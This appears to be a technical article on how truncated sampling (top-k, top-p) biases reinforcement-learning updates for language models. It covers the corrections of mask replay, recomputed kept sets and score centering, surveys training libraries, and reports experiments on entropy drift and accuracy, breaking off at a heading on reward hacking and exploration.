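Importance ratios can't correct for tokens that a truncated sampler never draws. To remove the bias, the sampler and the learner have to cover the same tokens. Turning truncation off achieves this. If truncation stays on, the learner can reuse the sampler's kept sets, recompute them from its own logits, or subtract the drift from each update.

### Sampling from the full vocabulary

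With no truncation and a temperature of 1, $\mu = \pi$ apart from numerical differences, and the ordinary policy gradient is correct. The experiments in *Stale but Stable* used this setup, which requires no extra code, storage or computation. The finished model doesn't depend on any truncation rule either, because training improved the unrestricted policy.

The drawback is that rollouts again include tokens from the unreliable tail. Some runs also need a mask, such as those where every rollout must parse or those that start from random weights, as TrufLL's did.

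### Replaying the stored mask

Mask replay keeps the truncation and turns the learner into a renormalized learner. During the rollout, the engine saves the kept set $S_t$ for each position along with the sampled token. During the update, the learner computes its logits as usual, divides them by the sampling temperature $T$, sets every logit outside $S_t$ to $-\infty$ and applies the softmax. The log-probability of the sampled token is then

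$$\log \pi_S(y_t \mid s_t) = \frac{z_{y_t}}{T} - \log \sum_{v \in S_t} \exp\!\left(\frac{z_v}{T}\right)$$

If the sampler in the four-token example draws the second token with an advantage of 1, an unrestricted learner changes the logits by −0.50, +0.70, −0.15 and −0.05, in units of the step size. With the mask, the changes are −0.526, +0.684, −0.158 and 0, which removes the drift.

The main cost is storage. Marek and Ryabinin calculate that the full log-probabilities for 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens, with a vocabulary of 152,000, would fill 20 terabytes. A mask needs much less, and how much depends on the format:

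| Stored for each sampled token | Bytes per token | Total for the batch |
|---|---|---|
| Every log-probability | 608,000 | 20 TB |
| One bit per vocabulary entry | 19,000 | 640 GB |
| 128 log-probabilities with token IDs | 1,024 | 34 GB |
| Up to 20 token IDs | 80 | 2.7 GB |

A list of token IDs works well with a small top-k. Top-p on its own can keep hundreds of tokens where the probability distribution is flat, so the lists vary in length. Where the rule keeps only one token, as it did at most positions in Wang and colleagues' runs with a nine-billion-parameter model, the program needs no list because the sampled token is the whole set.

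Inference engines can return a list of the most likely tokens, but this list can be too short to use as the mask. If the engine returns 20 candidates and top-p kept 60, the list omits 40 of the tokens that could have been sampled, and may omit the one that was. If a program then adds the sampled token to the learner's set but leaves it out of the sampler's total, it normalizes the two probabilities over different sets, which biases the ratio.

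With a grammar, the program usually doesn't need to store the mask. Whether a token is legal depends only on the text before it, so the learner can run the parser over the finished rollout and get the same sets. This also avoids storing very long lists of legal tokens, since almost any token is legal inside a JSON string. NLPO's sets come from its masking policy, so an implementer can either store them or rerun the masking policy before its next refresh.

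Replay restores the set of possible tokens, but not necessarily their relative probabilities. Some engines also apply a repetition penalty, which lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. The learner then has to apply the same penalty or correct for it with an importance ratio, which is valid once both distributions cover the same tokens.

### Recomputing the kept set

The learner can also apply the truncation rule to its own logits, which requires no extra data in the rollouts and no changes to the inference engine. The training library NeMo-RL takes this approach. NVIDIA's *nemo rl.algorithms.logits sampling utils* documents a filtering function adapted from vLLM's code, which makes the learner and the inference engine less likely to apply top-k or top-p differently.

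Recomputing takes memory and time because the learner has to filter the whole vocabulary at every position. At four bytes each, the logits for one response of 32,000 tokens with a vocabulary of 152,000 take up about 20 gigabytes before the filter makes any working copies. NVIDIA warns that large vocabularies can exhaust memory, so its function processes the tokens in chunks.

The learner's set of allowed tokens doesn't always match the sampler's, because small numerical differences can move a token across the threshold. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, about 0.06 per cent of sampled tokens fell outside the learner's set, or slightly more than one per 2,048-token response. Masking such a token would give it a probability of zero and a log-probability of $-\infty$. Wang and colleagues avoided this by adding the sampled token to the learner's set.

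That fix leaves a small bias. When the sampler draws the borderline token, the learner includes it in the set, and a positive advantage raises its logit. When the sampler draws another token, the learner excludes the borderline token, so it doesn't lower that token's logit. The two effects no longer cancel, but the error should be slight because this affects only 0.06 per cent of tokens.

The 0.06 per cent comes from runs that took one gradient step per batch, so the learner's weights were those that had written the text. The sets can differ much more if the rollouts are stale. Suppose the sampler had the usual probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 and kept the first three tokens under top-p at 0.9. By the time of the update, the learner's probabilities are 0.42, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.20. Recomputing top-p now keeps the first, second and fourth tokens. The table compares the importance ratios,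 with the sampled token added to the recomputed set if necessary:

| Sampled token | Sampler's probability | Learner, replayed set | Ratio | Learner, recomputed set | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.526 | 0.525 | 1.00 | 0.457 | 0.87 |
| Second | 0.316 | 0.375 | 1.19 | 0.326 | 1.03 |
| Third | 0.158 | 0.100 | 0.63 | 0.080 | 0.51 |
| Average over draws | | | 1.00 | | 0.86 |

Correct importance ratios average to 1 over the sampler's draws, as the ratios from the replayed set do. With the recomputed set, the learner assigns some probability to the fourth token, which the sampler couldn't draw, so support mismatch returns. The same problem can appear when a program takes several gradient steps on one batch. Recomputing therefore works best for training that uses each batch once, soon after the model generates it.

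### Centering the score

Marek and Ryabinin remove the drift by subtraction. The drift arises because a token's score, the gradient of its log-probability, doesn't average to zero under a mismatched sampler. Score centering subtracts that average from the score of the sampled token:

$$\tilde s(y) = \nabla \log \pi(y) - \sum_{v} \mu(v)\, \nabla \log \pi(v)$$

The centered score averages to zero over draws from $\mu$, so a constant advantage has no effect on the expected update. The correction depends only on the text so far and doesn't multiply anything by a large ratio, so it avoids the noise that leads engineers to cap importance ratios.

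Under truncation, score centering gives the same update as a renormalized learner. The renormalized log-probability is $\log \pi_S(y) = \log \pi(y) - \log \pi(S)$. With the kept set held fixed, the gradient of the second term is

$$\nabla \log \pi(S) = \frac{\sum_{v \in S} \nabla \pi(v)}{\pi(S)} = \sum_{v \in S} \frac{\pi(v)}{\pi(S)}\, \nabla \log \pi(v) = \sum_{v} \mu(v)\, \nabla \log \pi(v)$$

Score centering subtracts this same quantity. In the four-token example, the average score is +0.026, +0.016, +0.008 and −0.050. Subtracting it from the unrestricted update of −0.50, +0.70, −0.15 and −0.05 gives −0.526, +0.684, −0.158 and 0, the same update as mask replay. Wang and colleagues also checked the result in code on four sequences of 300 tokens. The two implementations' gradients differed by about three parts in a million, which is rounding error.

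The second equality in that chain holds for any learner, but the last requires $\mu$ to be the learner's own distribution restricted to $S$. If the engine's weights are older or less precise than the learner's, the two methods differ. For a sampled token, the centered update to the logits is proportional to $e_y - \mu$, and the renormalized update to $e_y - \pi_S$. A constant advantage therefore still has no average effect with centering, but with renormalization it pulls the learner toward the sampler. An exact importance ratio can remove that pull, since $\mu$ and $\pi_S$ now have the same support.

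Exact centering needs the sampler's probability for every token. To avoid storing them all, Marek and Ryabinin save only the 128 largest log-probabilities at each position, a set called the head, $H$. They fill in the rest with the learner's probabilities, scaled to the right total. The loss for one token is

$$L = -A\Big(\log \pi(y) - \sum_{v \in H} \mathrm{sg}\big[\mu(v) - \rho\,\pi(v)\big] \log \pi(v)\Big), \qquad \rho = \frac{1 - \mu(H)}{1 - \pi(H)}$$

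where sg marks a quantity that the optimizer treats as a constant. The sum covers only the head because the average score over the learner's whole distribution is zero, so the tail's contribution follows from the head's.

Training with this loss took less than 1 per cent longer than the baseline methods for models with 0.6 billion and 30 billion parameters. Saving 32 log-probabilities worked as well as saving 128, and both matched the exact version. Marek and Ryabinin measured the training times with their own sampler. They didn't measure how much returning the largest log-probabilities slows vLLM and SGLang, which can also do this.

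When the sampler truncates, the engine has to return log-probabilities from after truncation. If it returns log-probabilities from before truncation, $\mu(v)$ and $\pi(v)$ are almost equal, $\rho$ is about 1, and the correction is close to zero. The program runs normally, but the truncation drift remains.

The head also has to contain the whole kept set. If the program saved only two log-probabilities in the four-token example, $\rho$ would be 0.79, and the approximation would give the fourth token a probability of 0.039, although the sampler never draws it. A constant positive advantage would then lower that token's logit by 0.039 instead of 0.050, so most of the drift would remain. A head of 128 is large enough with top-k at 20 but may be too small for top-p alone at a position where the distribution is flat.

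Marek and Ryabinin tested centering with other kinds of mismatch: noise added to the sampler's weights, quantization (which stores numbers in fewer bits) and stale rollouts. They made each mismatch severe because milder ones didn't separate the best methods in short runs. With an 8-bit sampler and a 4-bit cache of earlier computations, the 30-billion-parameter model reached 30 per cent training accuracy with centering, 12 per cent with truncated importance sampling, and less than 5 per cent with every other method. With milder quantization, even the uncorrected policy gradient trained stably and reached 58 per cent.

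When the sampler received new weights only every 64 steps, centering worked best with an importance ratio. Centering removes the drift, but it still measures the relation between tokens and rewards under the old sampler, and the ratio partly corrects this. None of these experiments used truncation, so the case for centering a truncated sampler rests on its equivalence to renormalization and on Wang and colleagues' tests of the renormalized learner.

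### What a renormalized learner optimizes

With the kept sets held fixed, the learner-side remedies follow the gradient of the truncated policy's expected reward. Excluded tokens get no direct gradient, but their probabilities still change when the kept tokens' logits do. In the four-token example, rewarding the first token slightly raises the total probability of the kept tokens, and rewarding the second slightly lowers it.

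Since the reward depends only on the truncated policy, models with the same truncated policy earn the same reward, even if their full distributions differ. Suppose top-k keeps two tokens. One model gives its two likeliest tokens probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30. Another gives them 0.25 and 0.15 and spreads the remaining 0.60 over fifty other tokens. After truncation, both models give the two tokens probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375. Without truncation, the second model would pick one of the fifty untrained tokens 60 per cent of the time. Top-p limits this risk by capping the total probability of the excluded tokens.

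A model trained this way should therefore use the same truncation rule after training. Wang and colleagues tested all their nine-billion-parameter models with the truncated sampler, so their results support renormalization with that sampler but don't show how well the renormalized model works without it.

Masking also affects the KL penalty. Using the same mask for the starting model and the learner avoids the false divergence that comes from masking only one of them. But the penalty then doesn't limit how the learner's probabilities change for tokens outside the kept set. Limiting those changes requires a divergence over the full vocabulary.

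Holding the kept set fixed also ignores the sudden change in a token's probability when it crosses the threshold. Suppose the probabilities are 0.550, 0.345, 0.060 and 0.045. The first two total 0.895, so top-p at 0.9 keeps the third as well and gives it a renormalized probability of 0.063. If an update raises the total of the first two to 0.901, the third token's probability drops to zero. Such jumps are negligible at Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning's very low threshold, but at ordinary top-p settings they can be several percentage points.

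### Systems that correct for truncation

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from late 2025, with mask replay, which it calls Keep Sampling Mask. According to reading notes by jianyuh, the method preserves the top-p or top-k mask from sampling so that the old and current policies choose from the same tokens. DeepSeek paired it with Keep Routing, which makes the learner send each token through the same sub-networks that the inference engine used. DeepSeek also changed the KL estimator and dropped some badly mismatched responses from the loss, so the model's final scores don't isolate the mask's effect.

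*Stale but Stable* credits the masked-softmax formula to MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model from Microsoft AI (2026). Marek and Ryabinin note that Microsoft's runs diverged even though its engineers had tried to minimize the mismatch and sampled in 16-bit precision, so numerical precision alone was evidently not enough to keep training stable.

Wang and colleagues list two more recent systems that replay the mask, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 and Cognition's coding model SWE-1.7. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes asynchronous training that consumes between 2.7 and 3.7 billion tokens per step. If the model had sampled all of those tokens from a vocabulary of 152,000, masks with one bit per vocabulary entry would take more than 50 terabytes per step. Asynchronous training also produces stale rollouts, for which a replayed mask is more accurate than a recomputed one.

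Wang and colleagues document that two public training libraries changed how they handle truncation in October 2026. On 4 October, the PyTorch project torchtitan merged a code change (pull request 5021) that makes the program reject any top-p below 1 until the trainer can replay truncated sampling. On 16 October, Hugging Face merged pull request 7627 into TRL. TRL's asynchronous GRPO trainer now renormalizes log-probabilities over the top-k or top-p set, but its standard GRPO trainer still does not.

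### What public code and recipes do

These changes are part of a survey by Wang and colleagues, who read the source code of 19 trainers from 18 frameworks without running it. Four correct for truncation automatically, although one of them, slime, does so only for top-p. Three offer a correction that is off by default, and eleven have none:

| Treatment of truncation | Trainers |
|---|---|
| Mask replay, automatic | TRL (asynchronous GRPO), prime-rl, slime (top-p only) |
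| Mask replay, optional | SkyRL |
| Recomputed set, automatic | NeMo-RL (except min-p) |
| Recomputed set, optional | Unsloth |
| Score centering, optional | verl |
| Truncation forbidden | torchtitan |
| None | OpenRLHF, TRL (standard GRPO), Open Instruct, Megatron-LM, ROLL, AReaL, torchforge, tinker-cookbook, ART, Atropos, rLLM |

Omitting the correction does no harm while truncation is off, which it usually is. Twelve of the 19 trainers default to a temperature of 1, a top-p of 1 and no top-k. ROLL is the only one whose own defaults truncate. It also samples at a temperature of 0.95 without applying that temperature in the learner. Some older recipes also truncated, with settings such as a top-k of 50 or a min-p of 0.1. These appeared in early 2025 releases of TRL and in Unsloth's GRPO notebooks.

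Trainers that leave a setting blank are riskier. Megatron-LM's reinforcement-learning code doesn't send a top-k value to the inference server, so the server uses the one in the generation file, which comes with the model and lists recommended sampling settings. For Qwen3, that value is 20. An engineer could read the whole training configuration, find no mention of top-k, and still train on truncated samples.

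Wang and colleagues also classified technical reports and published recipes by how they sampled during training. They collected 123 but left 18 out of the count, because they had looked for those specifically among frameworks with truncating defaults. The other 105 divide as follows:

| Sampling during training | Reports and recipes |
|---|---|
| Full vocabulary, temperature matched | 46 |
| Truncated, no correction | 5 |
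| Truncated, with correction | 2 |
| Temperature that the learner doesn't apply | 2 |
| Not disclosed | 50 |

Sampling from the full vocabulary is the norm among the 55 that disclose their settings. Most reports on large models are in the last row, so the survey gives little information about how leading companies train. It lists only two corrected entries, although the same preprint names four systems that use mask replay. Some of the four may count as undisclosed because their reports describe the correction without giving the sampling settings.

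### Checking a training configuration

An engineer can find most of these problems before a long run begins:

1. Set temperature, top-p, top-k, min-p and any repetition penalty explicitly, and log the values that the inference engine actually applies. Otherwise the model's generation file may fill in whatever the configuration leaves out.
2. Turn truncation off unless there is a specific reason for it.
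3. If truncation stays on, choose a learner-side correction and confirm that it covers every rule in use. Several trainers handle top-p but not min-p. Importance ratios don't count as a correction.
4. Find out whether the engine's log-probabilities come from before or after truncation, and check again after each upgrade. According to the vLLM forum thread *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, that version changed what "processed" log-probabilities meant, so that they now include top-k and top-p filtering.
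5. On the first batch, add up the learner's probabilities over each kept set. The total should be 1. A lower total means that the learner is still using the full vocabulary.
6. If the learner recomputes its sets, log the share of sampled tokens that fall outside them. A share far above 0.06 per cent suggests stale weights or a difference between the two programs' rules.
7. Save the truncation settings with the finished model, and use them for evaluation and deployment.

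## Effects of uncorrected truncation on entropy and accuracy

Uncorrected truncation changes the policy's entropy. A truncated sampler is more concentrated than the learner, so entropy should fall when the drift pulls the learner toward the sampler and rise when it pushes the learner away. Wang and colleagues proved this in their October 2026 preprint, which also contains most of the controlled experiments on the subject.

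### The sign law

At a single position, raising token $v$'s logit by a small amount lowers entropy by that amount times

$$u_v = \pi(v)\,\big(\log \pi(v) + H\big)$$

This is positive for likely tokens and negative for unlikely ones. A constant advantage $c$ changes the logits by $\eta c(\mu - \pi)$ on average, so the expected change in entropy is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta H] \approx -\eta c\,\delta, \qquad \delta = \sum_v \big(\mu(v) - \pi(v)\big)\,u_v$$

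Wang and colleagues call $\delta$ the sharpness gap. For the four tokens with probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, $u$ is 0.224, −0.019, −0.113 and −0.093. Under top-p sampling at 0.9, the gap is 0.0094, so a constant advantage of +1 lowers entropy by $0.0094\eta$ and a constant advantage of −1 raises it by the same amount. With the full vocabulary, $\mu = \pi$, so the gap is zero.

The sign of the gap needs a proof because a positive advantage also raises the logits of the second and third tokens, which alone would raise entropy. By the sign law, the gap is always positive if the sampler is sharper than the policy, meaning that $\mu(v)/\pi(v)$ never falls as $\pi(v)$ rises. Top-k, top-p, min-p and temperatures below 1 meet this condition. A temperature above 1 makes the sampler flatter than the policy, which reverses the sign. If truncation follows a high temperature, the sign depends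 on the distribution.

Masks not derived from the current policy need not follow the same pattern. In the JSON example, where the grammar kept only 0.03 of the probability, the sampler is flatter than the policy. The gap is about −0.18, so a positive advantage would raise entropy. A lagging NLPO mask can also keep some unlikely tokens and exclude likelier ones, and then the law doesn't determine the sign.

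The proof covers small gradient steps at a position with its own logits. To check the result in a real network, Wang and colleagues trained two copies of a two-billion-parameter model on the same prompts for five steps, with every advantage set to +1 for one copy and −1 for the other. Under truncated sampling, the +1 copy's entropy ended 0.158 nats below the −1 copy's. With the full vocabulary, the two entropies ended 0.002 nats apart.

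### The net advantage of a group

Real advantages vary between responses. The constant part of a group's update is their average per token, which differences in length can make nonzero even when the advantages sum to zero. Wang and colleagues call it the token-weighted net advantage:

$$N = \frac{\sum_i \omega_i L_i A_i}{\sum_i \omega_i L_i}$$

Here $L_i$ is the length of response $i$, $A_i$ is its advantage, and $\omega_i$ is the weight the loss gives each of its tokens.

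Suppose a group has four responses. Two are correct, with 400 and 600 tokens. One is wrong, with 800 tokens, and one hits a limit of 2,000 tokens without an answer. If the last counts as a failure, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. With equal token weights, the net advantage is

$$N = \frac{0.5 \times 1{,}000 - 0.5 \times 2{,}800}{3{,}800} = -0.24$$

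The sign depends on what the program does with the over-length response:

| Treatment of the over-length response | Baseline | Net advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as a failure | 0.50 | −0.24 |
| Leave it out of the loss but not the baseline | 0.50 | +0.06 |
| Leave it out of both | 0.67 | −0.11 |
| Count it as a failure, weight the baseline by length | 0.26 | 0 |

In the second row, the over-length response lowers the baseline, which raises the other responses' advantages, but the loss excludes its negative advantage. Under truncated sampling, the way over-length responses are handled can therefore determine whether entropy rises or falls. Giving every response the same total weight also makes the net advantage zero if the loss includes all of them.

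Some drift remains even when the net advantage is zero, because failed responses tend to pass through positions where the model is less confident and truncation removes more. In a nine-billion-parameter model's rollouts, the average gap was 0.0055 per token for wrong answers and 0.0040 for correct ones, so wrong answers caused more drift than correct ones offset. Wang and colleagues call this part of the drift the gap covariance. In three batches from that model, with over-length responses counted as failures, the net advantage accounted for 66 to 78 per cent of the drift and the gap covariance for the rest.

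### Why a push speeds up and a pull slows down

A simple model shows how the drift feeds on itself. Suppose top-k keeps $k$ equally likely tokens and excludes the other $V-k$, which are also equally likely and have a total probability of $x$. A constant advantage $c$ raises each kept logit by $\eta c x/k$ and lowers each excluded logit by $\eta c x/(V-k)$. The excluded mass then changes at the rate

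$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\eta c\,\kappa\,x^2(1-x), \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{k} + \frac{1}{V-k}$$

Steps are larger when the excluded mass is larger, so a negative advantage raises that mass at an increasing rate, while a positive advantage lowers it at a decreasing rate. With time measured in units of $1/(\eta|c|\kappa)$, a negative advantage takes 17 units to raise the excluded mass from 3 to 6 per cent, then 9 to reach 12 per cent, 5 to reach 24 and 3 to reach 48. A positive advantage of equal size takes 34 units to halve the excluded mass from 3 per cent to 1.5, and 67 to halve it again.

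The reward signal usually makes the language model more confident, which counteracts a push from truncation toward higher entropy. In the mathematical model, the push keeps growing only if the total probability of the excluded tokens is above a threshold. Below that threshold, the reward signal outweighs the push. Top-p limits the push by capping the excluded probability, but combining it with top-k removes that cap.

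### Short runs with two billion parameters

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B on problems from the MATH dataset for 15 steps, with 16 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. The sampler applied top-k at 20 and then top-p at 0.95. Each batch produced one gradient step, and the loss had no KL penalty. Before every step, they measured entropy over the full vocabulary on the same 64 responses, which the starting model had written to held-out prompts, so only the weights could change the measurement.

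They compared three treatments of over-length responses, and in each case applied the same treatment to the 7 per cent of responses that ended early without a gradable answer. The table gives the entropy slope in thousandths of a nat per step, with standard errors over three seeds.

| Sampler and learner | Left out of the loss | Failures, length-weighted baseline | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average net advantage | +0.30 | 0 | −0.08 |
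| Truncated, uncorrected | −9.4 ± 0.2 | +2.4 ± 0.4 | +11.9 ± 0.6 |
| Full vocabulary | −0.4 ± 0.5 | −1.0 ± 0.3 | −1.1 ± 0.2 |
| Truncated, renormalized learner | +0.1 ± 0.1 | −0.3 ± 0.1 | −0.7 ± 0.3 |

Entropy started at 0.30 nats, so a slope of +11.9 raised it by more than half in 15 steps. Renormalizing the learner removed almost all of this increase, even though the sampler still truncated. The increase therefore came from the mismatch between sampler and learner rather than from the smaller choice of tokens.

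Leaving responses out of the loss also changes what the model trains on, so comparing the treatments doesn't isolate the effect of the net advantage. To isolate it, Wang and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they counted over-length responses as failures in every run and added a different constant to each group's advantages. Across 21 truncated runs, each increase of 0.1 in the net advantage lowered the entropy slope by about 0.0107. With the full vocabulary, the net advantage had no measurable effect. The entropy slope in truncated runs reached zero at a net advantage of +0.025, because the gap covariance still raised entropy slightly when the net advantage was zero.

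The sampler also affects the result as the law predicts. The next table gives the slope with over-length responses left out minus the slope with them counted as failures, again in thousandths of a nat per step. The learner always used the full vocabulary at a temperature of 1.

| Sampler | Difference in slope |
|---|---|
| Full vocabulary, temperature 1 | +0.7 |
| Top-p 0.99 | −5.9 |
| Top-k 20, then top-p 0.95 | −21.3 |
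| Top-p 0.8 | −36.5 |
| Temperature 0.7 | −33.9 |
| Temperature 1.2 | +33.1 |

At a temperature of 1.2, the order of the treatments reversed in all three seeds. Even top-p at 0.99 produced 28 per cent of the effect of the standard setting.

With exact importance ratios, 98 per cent of the difference remained, as expected when the average probability mass kept is 0.99. Taking four clipped updates per batch made the difference about seven times as large. With over-length responses counted as failures, entropy then rose by 0.124 and 0.140 nats per step in the two seeds, enough to double the starting entropy in about three steps. The same four updates had almost no effect with the full vocabulary. Truncation is therefore a greater concern when each batch is reused, as PPO normally does, than these single-update runs suggest.

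The size of the effect varies between models. On OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the difference between treatments was −2.7 and −2.9 in two seeds, about an eighth of the difference on Qwen3.5-2B, although the calculated drift was similar. The drift seems to predict the direction of the entropy change better than the size.

### What happens over a hundred steps

To see whether the change in entropy damages the model, Wang and colleagues ran longer training, taking Qwen3.5-2B up to 100 steps and testing it on 300 held-out problems. Accuracy started at 44 to 47 per cent. The runs in the last two rows use corrections that leave no first-order drift.

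| Training | Seeds | Final entropy | Accuracy, step 25 | Step 50 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated, failures | 3 | 4.4–5.5 | 28.1% | 0% | Stopped at 50 |
| Truncated, failures, length-weighted baseline | 3 | 4.5–6.5 | 55.7% | 23.0% | 22.2% |
| Truncated, left out of the loss | 3 | 0.07 | 64.7% | 65.1% | 64.8% |
| Full vocabulary, failures, length-weighted baseline | 2 | 0.22–0.26 | 58.3% | 65.7% | 69.7% |
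| Truncated, renormalized learner | 2 | 0.21–0.26 | 55.8% | 61.7% | 69.2% |
| Truncated, failures, gap-weighted baseline | 3 | 0.20–0.29 | 62.6% | 67.3% | 68.7% |

Counting over-length responses as failures raised entropy and reduced average accuracy from 45.8 per cent to zero by step 50. Entropy passed 0.5 nats at step 17 in every seed. For scale, an entropy of 5 nats is equivalent to choosing among about 150 equally likely tokens at each position.

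Setting the net advantage to zero delayed the entropy explosion by 17 or 18 steps but didn't prevent it, because the gap covariance kept raising entropy. With the full vocabulary, entropy didn't explode under the same baseline. Under top-p at 0.95 without top-k, entropy peaked at 1.4 and 1.7 nats and then fell, which fits the limit that top-p places on this effect.

Leaving over-length responses out of the loss had the opposite effect. Accuracy rose fastest in these runs but leveled off as entropy collapsed. Final accuracy averaged about four points below the renormalized learner's. This gap is too small to be certain of, because individual seeds ended between 60.7 and 68.7 per cent and sampling error on 300 problems is almost 3 points.

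High entropy kept rising only when the sampler and learner differed. To test whether it would rise regardless of the sampler, Wang and colleagues started some runs from a model with its logits divided by 1.2, which raised its initial entropy from 0.30 to 0.40 nats. With the full vocabulary, entropy fell back to about 0.30 nats. Under truncation with the length-weighted baseline, it passed 1 nat at steps 25 and 28, compared with steps 43 to 46 from the normal start.

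The gap-weighted baseline in the last row offsets the drift's effect on entropy by changing only the advantages. It weights each response's reward by the response's length and average sharpness gap, so that the net advantage and the gap covariance cancel within each group. It kept entropy stable for 100 steps. But it cancels only the first-order effect and needs the same full-vocabulary computation as renormalization, so renormalization is the better choice wherever the learner's code can be changed.

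Adding a small constant to the advantages was less reliable. With the length-weighted baseline plus 0.05, entropy fell to about 0.2 nats by steps 40 to 45 and then rose again. In one seed, accuracy fell from 68.0 per cent at step 75 to 33.3 per cent at step 100. Adding 0.13 to the ordinary failure rule worked for 100 steps, but an engineer would have to find that number by trial and error.

### Accuracy with nine billion parameters

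The larger experiment used MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B, a reasoning model. Wang and colleagues started from step 20 of an earlier run with uncorrected truncation and trained for ten more steps under each condition, with four seeds. Every run counted over-length responses as failures and penalized long answers.

| Training for ten steps | Held-out | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | Entropy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
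| Truncated, uncorrected | 75.3% | 85.0% | 32.1% | +0.215 |
| Truncated, length-weighted baseline | 83.5% | 92.4% | 41.7% | +0.016 |
| Truncated, renormalized learner | 84.2% | 91.5% | 39.4% | +0.035 |
| Full vocabulary | 84.0% | 92.2% | 40.2% | +0.007 |

Renormalization gained 8.8 points over the uncorrected learner on the held-out problems (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 15.1), with a gain in every seed. The length-weighted baseline gained 8.2 points (4.2 to 12.1) with truncation but only 0.2 with the full vocabulary, so its benefit came from countering the effects of truncation. The baseline's success here is consistent with its failure at two billion parameters, where the explosion came after step 30.

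The comparison with the starting point is weaker because the model's score of 78.7 per cent before the ten steps came from a single evaluation, with a standard error of about 2.4 points. The uncorrected learner's fall to 75.3 per cent could partly be noise.

Some of the gains may also come from repairing earlier damage rather than avoiding new damage, because the model had already trained for 20 steps with uncorrected truncation. Resetting the optimizer's memory of past gradients left the benefit of the length-weighted baseline largely intact (6.3 and 8.7 points in two seeds), but the weights still came from the uncorrected run. A run corrected from the first step would give a cleaner estimate at this size.

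### Evidence from other groups

All of these experiments used mathematics problems, and no other group has tested the sign law. Wang and colleagues cite some independent evidence that uncorrected truncation causes trouble, from three 300-step runs by contributors to Hugging Face's TRL library, each training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Over the last 20 steps, entropy averaged 3.63 nats in the run with top-p at 0.95 and top-k at 512, compared with 0.69 with top-p off and 0.54 with truncation and a renormalized learner. The first run already used importance ratios computed against the truncated distribution. Each setting had only one run, so the exact values mean little, but the gap between 3.63 and the others is large.

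Microsoft AI observed a faster failure while training MAI-Thinking-1 with top-p at 0.97. When the learner's softmax included tokens outside the kept set, training could diverge within a few steps. Replaying the mask substantially reduced the divergence between the policies, though the technical report gives no figures for this comparison. Under the report's standard settings, the learner took five gradient steps between updates to the sampler's weights, and rollouts could be up to 40 gradient steps old. Repeated updates made the effect of truncation much larger in the two-billion-parameter runs, which may help explain why this failure was so fast.

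Lowering the sampling temperature also sharpens the sampler's distribution, but without truncating it. Pan (2026), in *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on grade-school mathematics with a sampling temperature of 0.8 and a learner temperature of 1. Without importance ratios, accuracy rose above 80 per cent and then collapsed in all three seeds, ending at 3, 35 and 29 per cent. With them, the runs ended at about 86 per cent. This fits the theory, since importance ratios can correct for a difference in temperature. But the sampler's weights were up to 95 steps old, and a run without importance ratios at a temperature of 1 also lost accuracy, so the sharper sampler may not have caused the collapse alone.

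Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, studied a sampler that stored its weights in 8 bits and drew from the full vocabulary. A small model trained on arithmetic puzzles without correction reached 26.4 per cent test accuracy. Score centering raised this to 46.5 per cent, the same as training without the mismatch. Removing drift can therefore restore accuracy under a mismatch other than truncation. This makes the truncation results more believable, although the experiment did not test truncation itself.

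Truncation is dangerous when updates lower the probability of sampled tokens, and its effect fades when they raise it, but other mismatches between the sampler and the learner can behave differently. Marek and Ryabinin added noise to the sampler's weights and found that training was least stable when every reward was 0 or 1 with no baseline, so that updates only raised the probability of sampled tokens. A likely reason is that a noisy sampler stays different from the learner however far the learner moves, while a truncated sampler becomes nearly identical to the learner once the learner puts almost all its probability on the kept tokens.

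### What to log

Training accuracy is a poor warning. In the 15-step runs under truncation, batch accuracy was between 0.56 and 0.59 under all three treatments, while entropy rose in one and fell in another. Four measurements are more informative:

- **Entropy over the full vocabulary, on fixed text.** An estimate from the renormalized probabilities of sampled tokens describes only the truncated policy. With top-k at 20, that entropy can't exceed 3.0 nats, even if the full distribution has reached 6.
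- **Net advantage.** This needs only the lengths, advantages and loss weights of the responses. Under a sharper sampler, a persistently negative value warns of rising entropy and a clearly positive one of falling entropy.
- **Kept mass under the full-vocabulary learner.** A falling average means that the learner is moving probability to tokens the sampler can't draw. The lowest values matter as well, because a few uncertain positions can start the feedback while the average is still close to 1.
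- **Average sharpness gap.** In the two-billion-parameter runs that exploded, it rose from 0.003 to between 0.04 and 0.08 before entropy neared its maximum. In the runs where entropy collapsed, it fell below 0.0003.

Some common diagnostics do not reliably detect the problem. The effective sample size measures how unevenly importance ratios weight the data. In Li, Zhou and Lan's experiments with an outdated sampler, importance sampling failed when the effective sample size fell below half its maximum. Under truncation, the ratios are kept masses, which are often nearly equal. If half the positions have a kept mass of 1 and half have 0.95, the effective sample size is 99.9 per cent of the maximum, even though the drift remains. The KL divergence between learner and sampler is also an unreliable warning. In Pan's experiments, it passed 1 nat 79 steps before accuracy fell in one run, and up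 to 27 steps after accuracy fell in others.

Automatic entropy control can hide entropy drift caused by uncorrected truncation. Microsoft AI kept entropy near a target of 0.3 nats by adjusting PPO's upper clipping limit after every step. With a controller like this, drift could first appear as a clipping limit that keeps moving in one direction, so the limit is worth logging along with entropy.

If entropy starts to move, an engineer can train two copies of the model from the same checkpoint for about 15 steps, one with truncation and one without. If entropy moves only in the copy with truncation, truncation is the likely cause. Running this test early helps because returning to an older checkpoint may not undo the damage. Microsoft AI found that when numerical mismatch made a run collapse, the instability was often in the weights many steps before the collapse.

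## What a restricted vocabulary does to reward hacking and exploration

Correcting the learner stops truncation from pushing entropy up or down, but the excluded tokens are still missing from the rollouts. Some of them would have led to nonsense that a faulty reward function scores highly, and others would have started correct answers that the model rarely samples.

### How far a masked policy can move

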